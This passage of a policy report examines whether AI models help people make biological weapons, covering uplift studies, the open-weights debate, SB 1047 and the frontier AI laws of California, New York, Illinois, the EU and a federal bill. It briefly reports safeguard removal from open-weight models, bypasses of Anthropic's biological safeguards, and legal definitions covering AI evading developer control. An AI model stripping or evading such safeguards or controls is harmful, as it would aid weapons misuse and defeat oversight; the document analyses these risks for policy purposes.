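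### Controls on models or on materials

Much of the disagreement came from studying different kinds of AI. The Academies asked whether specialised models could design new weapons, while CSIS gave equal attention to whether chatbots could teach novices to make existing ones, so their conclusions could both be right. Because the Academies' committee largely set aside the question of chatbots, its report is weak grounds for dismissing the danger from them.

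There is more real disagreement about which safeguards to use. Controls on models can stop a request before an attacker has obtained anything, and a company can tighten them quickly. They work badly once a model's weights are public. Steph Guerra, who led RAND's strategy, said her team had found it "pretty trivial and low-cost" to remove the safeguards from open-weight models (RAND, *Biosecurity in the Age of AI*, 2026). Safeguards on closed models can also be bypassed. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that people had got around its biological safeguards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*. They were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim they meant harm.

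Controls on materials work whichever AI model an attacker used, if any. However, they miss anyone who does not order from a screened supplier, and many depend on lists of known dangers, so a design unlike anything listed could pass. CSIS counted 63 agents and toxins on the main American list, and about 150 when it added those under export control. Biological models therefore weaken the best argument for relying on physical controls, as open weights do for relying on the models' own safeguards.

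This is a good reason to use several layers, as most of these bodies now recommend, but it is not a basis for choosing which layer to fund first. The Federation's experts favoured measures outside the models, while Sherwood-Randall's team put rules for frontier models first. A separate Belfer Center paper proposed licensed private auditors for those models and warned that excessive regulation could slow American medicine and AI.

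The bodies also differ on how open data should be. The Academies wanted more of it made public, but Guerra told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that access to the most easily misused datasets should depend on who requests it. Her proposal would reduce the risk from open tools, but scientists outside well-known institutions would have to prove that they were legitimate.

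### The 2025 findings that newer models have overtaken

The Academies' statement that no tool could design a virus from scratch is no longer true in general. By October 2026, RAND (2026) was citing an experiment in which AI models had designed new viruses. The viruses infect bacteria, not people, so the experiment does not contradict the committee's more important judgement about epidemics. Guerra said in August that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

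Assessments of chatbots became outdated faster. In early 2025, OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, a phrase CSIS repeated. By July, OpenAI was treating a new product as highly capable in biology, as a precaution. In January 2026, the Federation published a background paper for its round table that called AI's help "currently marginal", citing RAND's 2024 experiment and OpenAI's tests of GPT-4. A month earlier, AISI had reported a large effect on written plans. In July 2026, the Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* stated that chatbots could give "meaningful technical guidance" throughout the engineering of a pathogen.

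The Academies' point about physical production has held up better. An attacker with a good design or plan still has to make the agent and get it to work, and Guerra listed the same obstacles in October 2026. The committee thought better automated laboratories might reduce these obstacles in future.

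## The 2024 disputes over open-weight models and California's SB 1047

Through 2023, the claim that AI could help people make weapons had led to few requirements for AI developers. The leading companies had made voluntary promises, and Biden's order required a few of them to file reports. In 2024, governments considered two stronger measures. One would limit the publication of model weights. The other, California's SB 1047, would let the state sue developers for failing to guard against catastrophes. People who stood to lose from these measures began to examine the evidence more closely. Some disputed the claim about weapons, while others accepted it but objected to the proposed measures.

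### Why open weights raised the stakes

Even supporters of open release accept that a developer cannot recall published weights or ensure that the model's safeguards stay in place (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, 2024).

The main argument for limiting open-weight releases is that they cannot be reversed. Officials who delay a harmless model can allow it later, but they cannot recall a dangerous one after its release. Anyone who later finds a way to make that model more capable can apply the discovery to an existing copy. Supporters of limits therefore need to show only a reasonable chance that some future release will be dangerous and that nobody will recognise the danger in time, even if today's models are safe.

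Delaying the release of open models also has drawbacks. Open models let hospitals and banks work on confidential data without sending it to an AI company. Scientists can repeat an experiment on an open model years later, whereas companies often retire closed models. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at commercial prices, more than most university groups could spend.

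### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor and colleagues argued that the debate had skipped the question of how much risk open models add to what already exists. They proposed a six-step test. An analyst first describes the threat, including the attackers and their resources, then establishes how large the risk is without open models and what defences exist. The analyst next looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

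Kapoor and colleagues applied the six-step test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. The 2023 biosecurity study by Gopal and colleagues left out four steps, including evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues cautioned that this made the study insufficient by itself, not wrong. They also observed that the accurate information an open model gave about dangerous pathogens was available on the internet, and that a lack of information might not be what stops attackers.

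Some of the paper's 25 authors worked for organisations with a stake in open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub. But the test's results do not always favour open release. When the group applied it to sexual images of real people made without their consent, they found that open image generators had added considerable risk.

The result depends heavily on what a model is compared with. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises an earlier policy brief by some of the same researchers, which suggested comparing open models either with closed models or with older technology. Suppose 2 per cent of novices can complete a harmless stand-in task with the internet alone, 3 per cent with last year's best open model and 4 per cent with a new one. The new model raises the success rate by two percentage points compared with the internet alone, but by only one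 compared with last year's model. If developers compare each release only with the previous one, every release can look acceptable while the total risk keeps growing.

The two sides also disagreed about the burden of proof. Under the marginal-risk test, people who want restrictions must show that a model adds danger, whereas the argument from irreversibility puts the burden on developers to show that it does not. Kapoor and colleagues conceded that their test could not settle whether to release a model, because it does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of.

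### The two studies of January 2024

Two new experiments compared chatbots with the internet, which the demonstrations of 2023 had not done. Mouton, Lucas and Guest's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (RAND, 2024) reported the first. According to Walsh (2024) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, RAND recruited 15 groups of three people to play attackers and asked each group to plan a biological attack in one of four scenarios. All the groups could use the internet. In each scenario, one group also had a chatbot, and another had a different chatbot.

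No group produced a workable plan, and the plans made with chatbots were marginally less viable than those made with the internet alone, according to DailyAI. RAND concluded that existing models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. Walsh quoted the stronger claim that language models "do not increase the risk", but thought this might be overstated because RAND had tested only planning. Mouton warned that future models might close the gap in knowledge.

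OpenAI published the second study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, on 31 January 2024. It tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use both the internet and GPT-4. The biologists' version of GPT-4 did not refuse dangerous questions. Gryphon Scientific wrote five research tasks, and its specialists marked the answers without knowing who had used the model.

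On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41 points, perhaps only because chatbots write at length. None of the gains was statistically significant, and using the model did not save participants any time.

A result that is not statistically significant could plausibly be due to chance, but it does not show that the chatbot had no effect. If a chatbot doubled the true success rate on a task from 20 to 40 per cent, a trial with 25 people in each group, the size of OpenAI's comparisons, would miss the difference more often than not. OpenAI acknowledged that its study could detect only very large effects. RAND's study was even smaller, and because every group's plan failed, it had little chance of showing whether chatbots helped anyone succeed.

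Both sides could use the studies. Kapoor and colleagues cited them as finding that language models did not significantly increase access to the information needed for an attack. OpenAI thought its results suggested that GPT-4 might help experts find such information, and called for more research. Together, the studies gave reasonable support for opposing restrictions on models as capable as GPT-4, but much less for permanently exempting open weights.

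### The federal recommendation on open weights

Biden's executive order had asked the Commerce Department for a report on open-weight models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, on 30 July 2024. It considered three policies: restricting open weights, monitoring them while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness.

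NTIA advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict them "at this time", and its fact sheet applied the advice to "currently available systems". The agency had adopted a marginal-risk analysis, as Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) points out. The outcome was a clear success for Kapoor and colleagues' framing of the question and for companies such as Meta.

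The recommendation was also conditional. NTIA wanted officials to collect and evaluate evidence and act if the risks grew, and it left open the option of restricting access later. But the agency admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively. Developers could benefit from the decision immediately, while protection against a more dangerous future model depended on work the government had yet to do. Less than six months later, Trump revoked the order that had commissioned the report.

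### What SB 1047 would have required

Meanwhile, California's legislature was considering a law for the most expensive models, open or closed. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The state Senate approved it in May by 32 votes to 1, according to California Compute, and the legislature passed the final version in August. Brice (2024) reported in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that, without a federal law, the bill would have set a de facto national standard.

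The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the same compute threshold as Biden's order. Meta's largest open model at the time, Llama 3.1, had used about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, less than two-fifths of the threshold. The argument over open weights was therefore mostly about the next generation of models.

SB 1047 was meant to prevent "critical harms", as Gluck (2024) explained in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*. The final text listed four kinds:

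- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage;
- the same amount of harm from an AI system that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

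Wiener's bill counted a harm only if a model had caused or "materially enabled" it, and excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The bill thus contained a version of the marginal-risk test, although its opponents seldom acknowledged this.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety plan and be able to carry out what the bill called a "full shutdown" (quoted in Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*). The developer would also have had to test the model before release and withhold it if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill also provided for outside audits, reports of safety incidents and protection for whistleblowers.

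The shutdown duty alarmed developers of open models, who can't switch off other people's copies. Wiener amended the bill so that this duty covered only copies under the developer's control. He also made anyone who spent more than $10 million on modifying a model responsible for the new version. The duty to prevent unreasonable risk still extended to modified versions, so a company considering an open release would have had to ask what its model could do after someone removed the safeguards.

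In August, Wiener made larger concessions. He dropped the proposed state agency for frontier models and the criminal penalties for making false statements to it. The bill now required developers to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law, instead of providing "reasonable assurance" of safety. The state attorney general could seek financial penalties only after harm had occurred or when a threat was imminent.

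### Objections to the danger and to the law

Wiener argued that he was asking companies to run tests they had already promised. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award with Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, supported him. In an open letter with Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, they called the bill a bare minimum, and light regulation relative to the size of the risks. Part of their case was that developers should check whether their models were dangerous even if no one knew when a model would become so.

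LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, considered fears of catastrophe from existing kinds of AI far-fetched and thought governments should regulate uses of AI rather than research. Several Democratic members of Congress from California also objected that the bill focused on hypothetical extremes. The RAND and OpenAI studies supported these objections in 2024, but stronger evidence of danger could weaken them later.

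Most of the other objections did not depend on whether the danger was real. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and entrepreneur, argued that the bill would punish developers for what other people did with their models, discourage open release and deprive universities of models to study. Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator made a similar case on behalf of start-ups. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House, called the bill well-intentioned but ill informed, and warned about its effects on California's AI industry. OpenAI argued that Congress should set the rules because the subject concerned national security.

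Few start-ups spend $100 million on training one model, which weakened the investors' argument. Li's point about open release was stronger. A start-up or laboratory too small for the bill to cover might still lose access to a large model if Meta decided that publishing it was too legally risky. That loss might be worth accepting if the model was dangerous enough, and the bill would have left the company to judge the danger first.

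Companies concerned about AI-assisted biological weapons disagreed about SB 1047. Anthropic had done more than any other company to publicise the risk, yet in July it offered to support the bill only if Wiener amended it. It objected to government enforcement before any harm had occurred, and preferred to hold companies liable after a catastrophe if their safety plans had been inadequate. Wiener accepted many of its proposals. On 21 August Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain. OpenAI, which was also testing its models for biological risk, still opposed the bill.

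### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, after what Brice called "an intense lobbying campaign" by the technology industry. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for an AI catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security". In the veto message, quoted by The Hill, he wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

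Newsom's objection to regulating models by size had merit in biology, because SB 1047 would have covered the largest chatbots but, like the Romney framework, missed specialised biological models. But this was a reason to extend the bill rather than veto it, and the veto left California without rules for either kind of model. His objection was weaker for chatbots, because the largest ones had usually been the most capable.

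The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world (*Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024). The governor's office had said the bill fell short of "a flexible, comprehensive solution" (Crouse, *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*, 2024), and it announced other measures the same day. Newsom asked Li and other academics to help the state develop evidence-based rules. The following year, Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed.

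### The laboratory trial of 2025

The best public evidence on whether chatbots help novices in a laboratory came too late for either dispute. In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. The team randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The models ran without the companies' safety classifiers.

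Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus, and the team supplied a fully equipped laboratory but no technical instruction. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). So few people succeeded that the result is compatible with very different effects. The 95 per cent confidence interval puts the success rate with chatbots anywhere from about a quarter of the rate without them to 2.6 times that rate. If chatbots had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. The team had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8 per cent with only the internet and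 40.4 per cent with a chatbot.

People with chatbots did slightly better on other measures. 68.8 per cent of them succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without chatbots, a difference just short of statistical significance. They also finished that task about six days sooner. The team then pooled all five tasks and estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate deserves less weight than the main result because the team devised the analysis after seeing how few people had finished, but it suggests that any average benefit was modest.

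Tests on computers had very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on biology tasks as novices without them. AISI had also found a large effect on written plans. At first sight, the contrast supports the old argument that people without tacit knowledge could obtain good instructions but could not carry them out.

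Further details of the trial complicated that reading. Joe Torres, one of its leaders, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the chatbots would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reported SecureBio and RAND's analysis of the chatbot transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one task, in which participants had to choose the right materials and method before starting the physical work. Of the 77 people with chatbots, 56 appeared to have chosen the right materials, and 12 of those succeeded. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination that could have worked.

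The success rate among people who had a chance was therefore 12 in 29, or 41 per cent, compared with the 21 per cent implied by the original count. Many of the others failed because of mistakes made before the physical work, and the chatbots often gave wrong advice. Better advice would not necessarily raise the overall success rate to 41 per cent, because the 29 may have been more able than the rest. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of these mistakes, which suggests that a new trial could find a larger benefit.

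The trial supports those who argued in 2024 that warnings about chatbots went beyond the evidence. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models and had a researcher on the trial team, reported that several people lowered their estimates of the risk because of the result. The transcript analysis supports the other side, because it attributes part of the failure to the weakness of models that companies have since improved. It also supports the warning about both 2024 studies, that a result for one generation of models is little evidence about the next.

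Luca Righetti, the METR researcher, proposed running a large trial about every six months and relying on quicker tests in between. If a trial showed that a closed model was riskier than expected, its developer could tighten the safeguards. He noted that this plan does not suit open-weight models, because nobody can reverse their release.

### Testing a model before opening it

OpenAI offered one answer to that problem in August 2025 by publishing gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to estimate how dangerous a skilled user could make the model by altering it, focusing on biology and cybersecurity. The altered version did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its threshold for high risk in either field. It might have slightly increased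 what users could do in biology compared with other open models. The company said these results contributed to its decision to release the models.

This kind of test assumes that a developer cannot count on its safeguards after publishing the weights, which was the main argument for limits. The result favours open release because it suggests that this particular model added little danger. Comparing the model with o3 was more useful than comparing it only with other open models, since a fixed threshold does not rise with each new release. But OpenAI set the threshold, ran the test and had a commercial interest in the result, and it could not test techniques that nobody had yet invented.

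No law required other developers to adopt the standards that OpenAI and Anthropic had set for themselves. In *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, Goldsmith argued in 2026 that many laboratories outside the United States had not accepted those standards. Because anyone can download an open model from another country, he wanted the United States and China to agree on common rules for the biological risks.

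## How frontier AI laws define catastrophe

California passed the first American law on frontier AI, Scott Wiener's SB 53, a year after Governor Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047. In the meantime, a study that Newsom commissioned from Fei-Fei Li and two colleagues found growing evidence that AI models contributed to CBRN risks "for novices" and to concerns about loss of control (quoted in Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard*, 2025). Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* noted that signing SB 53 would make California the first state to regulate catastrophic risk from AI. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and New York and Illinois then copied most of it.

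### One weapons clause in three states

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

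SB 53 requires both the scale of harm and one of these three kinds of conduct, though Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the casualty figure beside the conduct as if any one item were enough. Expert help with a weapon that could injure only ten people is not a catastrophic risk under the statute unless property damage could exceed $1 billion.

Weapons come first in the list, but the order has no legal effect because any one kind of conduct is enough to meet the definition. The drafters probably took the sequence of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control from earlier texts. It matches the three examples in Biden's 2023 executive order, and SB 1047 also began its list of harms with CBRN weapons.

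New York's legislature had passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with a different definition of catastrophe, set at 100 deaths or serious injuries. The act barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, but only after negotiating changes with lawmakers. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment repealed the original text, including the ban on release. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York and California now use the same definition of catastrophic risk.

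Illinois followed in early July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, as JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reported. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as using "the same core regulatory template". The shared wording makes compliance easier for companies, but it also makes the states' agreement weak evidence about the danger, because the three legislatures adopted one definition rather than each concluding separately that CBRN weapons should come first.

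### The European and federal versions

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates "systemic risk" and sets no casualty threshold. Systemic risk means roughly the large-scale harm that the most advanced general-purpose models could do to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act's preamble mentions CBRN weapons, and its Code of Practice lists them first among four risks. Unlike the American laws, the Code covers accidents as well as attacks. It also applies both to models that make weapons accessible to more people and to models that make them more harmful.

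US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists four other sponsors, two from each party. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps California's figures but replaces "expert-level" in the weapons clause with a requirement that the model's assistance be "not publicly available". It also adds "cyber weapon" to the four CBRN categories.

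| Law | Weapons clause | Scale | Causal link | Public information | Other harms listed | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (2025) | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | The developer's work on the model materially contributes to the harm | Excluded if a source other than an AI foundation model offers it in much the same form | Cyberattacks and serious crimes without human oversight; evading control | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish risk assessments; report serious incidents within 15 days |
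| New York RAISE Act, as amended (2026) | Same as California | Same | Same | Same | Same | As in California, but with 72 hours to report and a duty to register |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Same as California | Same | Same | Same | Same | As in New York, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act (2024) and Code of Practice (2025) | Enabling CBRN attacks or accidents | No fixed number | The risk comes from the model's most advanced capabilities and can spread at scale | No general exclusion | Loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation | Test models, reduce risks, secure the model and report serious incidents |
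| FRONTIER Act, as introduced (2026) | Help with a CBRN or cyber weapon that is not publicly available | Same as California | Same as California | Excluded as in California, and again in the weapons clause | Same as California | Federal minimum standards, audits and 72-hour reports; licensed assessors for the largest developers; emergency orders |

### An incident with 60 deaths

Suppose one person kills 60 people in a single attack with a CBRN weapon. Investigators find that a large developer's frontier model gave the attacker expert-level help that no book or website offered, and that the attack would probably have failed without it.

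This incident fits the definition in all three state laws because more than 50 people died in one event, the model contributed materially, and its help was of the kind the weapons clause covers. It also fits the definition in the FRONTIER Act, which depends on whether the help was publicly available, not on how expert it was. In Europe the number of victims would hardly matter, since the Code applies to any CBRN attack that a model enables and the AI Act counts even one death as a serious incident. But under New York's original text, 60 deaths would have been too few unless at least 40 other people were seriously injured or the damage reached $1 billion.

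Exactly 50 deaths would not meet the threshold in the American laws on their own, although the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the figure as "50+". Twenty deaths and 31 serious injuries would meet it, because the laws count deaths and serious injuries together. Two attacks with 30 deaths each would not qualify if a court treated them as separate incidents, and the laws do not define a single incident.

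The public-information exclusion would apply if the model had only repeated a page from a textbook. Like the similar exclusion in SB 1047, it is harder to apply if the model combined scattered public facts, corrected the attacker's misunderstandings and answered follow-up questions. The state laws exclude only "information" available in "a substantially similar form", and such tailored advice is not public even when each fact in it is. The developer and the state would probably disagree about whether coaching counts as information.

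A developer cannot claim the exclusion just because a rival chatbot gives the same answer, since the other source must be something "other than a foundation model". This prevents companies from comparing each release only with the one before. The FRONTIER Act contains the same exclusion, but its weapons clause does not repeat that qualification. A developer might therefore argue that help from a free, downloadable model is already publicly available, which would weaken the bill.

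The state laws cover expert-level assistance from a model whatever the attacker's own skill, while Biden's order concerned help for "non-experts". A trained chemist who used the model to solve a difficult problem would therefore be covered. This is an improvement, given SecureBio's later concern about expert users.

The definitions also require the risk to be foreseeable. If people died because a model had an ability nobody had expected, its developer could argue that the deaths did not result from a "catastrophic risk" in the legal sense and that it had no duty to report them as such. By 2026 this argument would be difficult to make about weapons, because the leading companies already tested their models for this danger.

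### What companies must do

New York would require the developer to report the incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours, but meeting the definition would not by itself make the developer pay damages for the 60 deaths. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A developer violates the act by failing to publish a required document, report an incident, tell the truth about risks, or follow its own framework. Victims cannot sue under the act, but they keep their rights under other laws.

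Most of the duties apply before any incident. Under the state laws, a large developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue) writes a framework that sets out the level of ability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. It tests new models against that level, decides what safeguards to apply, and publishes a summary of the results when it releases a model. It also sends the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. In California these go to the Office of Emergency Services, according to the official digest on CalMatters. Because the definition names weapons, a company that leaves them out of its assessments cannot claim to have covered catastrophic risk.

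This turns much of what companies promised in Seoul into law. They still choose their own thresholds, but they can now be fined for breaking their own rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, objected that SB 53 would let a company identify a catastrophic risk without having to mitigate it. That is largely right, because the law requires a company to describe and follow its approach to mitigation but sets no minimum. It may even encourage companies to make vague or limited promises, which are harder to break. The defence of SB 53 is that no reliable standard for adequate mitigation existed yet, and that published promises at least let outsiders compare companies. However, companies may redact passages to protect trade secrets or public safety, and they have the strongest reason to do so when describing tests of whether a model could help someone build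 weapons.

New York's reporting rules, and those in the version of the Illinois bill published as the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, require theft of a model's weights to be reported only if it results in death or injury. Someone could therefore steal a model that gives expert help with weapons without the theft itself triggering a report. The FRONTIER Act would require a report of any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights.

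Illinois added the strongest compliance check of any state. An auditor with no financial interest in the company must examine whether it has followed the law's framework and disclosure rules, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the findings. The audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028, a year after the law takes effect, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

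The FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed outside body. At least every six months, that body would judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For example, if a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of enabling an attack that kills 10,000 people, the expected loss would be ten lives, and a model that speeds up medical research might save more. A sufficiently useful model could therefore pass despite a considerable risk, and the assessors would have to estimate both the benefits and the risk with very little data.

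The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. A company that disobeyed could face penalties of $10 million a day. In Europe, companies that sign the Code promise not to proceed with a model whose risks they judge unacceptable. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

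### Objections to the definitions

Critics can fairly call the threshold of 50 arbitrary. New York halved its threshold within a year, mainly to match California. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill, so a similar attack would count only if it caused more than $1 billion in damage. Any number would exclude some serious attacks, but SB 1047 had used the phrase "mass casualties" without a number, which left developers to guess what it covered. The exact number matters less before a model's release than after an incident, because nobody can test whether a model might help to kill 40 people or 60.

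Another objection is that laws built around weapons and sudden disasters neglect slower harms. The American definitions do exclude these harms, because they require a single incident. None would apply if a chatbot contributed to 500 deaths, one at a time, over several years. But states can still address such harms in other laws, and the New York act's duties add to those under other laws. The EU regulates AI in hiring and policing through other parts of its AI Act. The objection is stronger if it is about the time legislators spend on catastrophes instead of slower harms. It would also be stronger if a federal law on catastrophes prevented states from acting on other subjects.

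The laws' exclusion of specialized biological AI models is harder to defend. All four American texts cover only foundation models, which must be trained on broad data, designed for general use and adaptable to many tasks. A model trained only on genomes is therefore not covered, however large or dangerous it is. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model has a similar effect. Newsom raised this problem when he vetoed SB 1047, but later signed a law with the same omission.

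A separate bill before the Illinois General Assembly acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose a significant catastrophic risk in future and require more legislation. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, defended that bill's narrow scope in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, saying that it covered a "handful of companies" and spared start-ups. This is a good reason not to impose the same audits on a university laboratory, but it does not explain why a laboratory that trains a model on data about dangerous pathogens should have no duties at all.

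These laws might still cover the help a general-purpose AI agent gave by operating a biological model for its user, but they would not cover an expert who used the biological model directly. The FRONTIER Act would also make this gap hard to close by regulation, because it lets officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it.

### Federal proposals after the November elections

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. That draft included a three-year limit on state laws, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (2026) that it would turn the existing floor on state legislation into "a federal ceiling". Two narrower federal proposals from 2026 are the AI Incident Reporting Act, which covers incident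 reports, and the ATOMIC Act, which covers testing AI for nuclear risks.

Preemption, the power of federal law to override state law, became the main dispute over the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind the bill targeted. States could still protect minors, enforce general laws and regulate how people use AI. The bill would therefore mainly override the state rules that address CBRN weapons.

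Supporters of one national standard argue that it is impractical for companies to follow many sets of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The argument is stronger for AI law in general than for catastrophic risk, which three states already define the same way. Opponents reply that Congress has not acted and might lock in weak rules. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah who opposes the time limit, as saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Fiefia would still leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government.

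In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That December President Trump tried to restrain the states without a new statute, signing an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the Federal Trade Commission has the authority to override state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

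The elections of 3 November 2026 changed the balance in Congress, with Democrats winning at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which weaker state laws would give way but more protective ones would survive. The outline does not specify whether officials would compare whole laws or single provisions to decide which were more protective. The choice could matter for California, whose 15-day deadline for reporting an incident is weaker than the bill's 72 hours, but another part of the same law might be stronger. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

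Lau and colleagues also relay a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead with a new version of the bill without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. It would require more incident reports and add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. Losing Republican support would make the bill harder to enact, because Democrats will not have the 60 votes usually needed in the Senate, or the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. H.R. 9925 will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

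## Biosecurity in US and UK security policy since 2025

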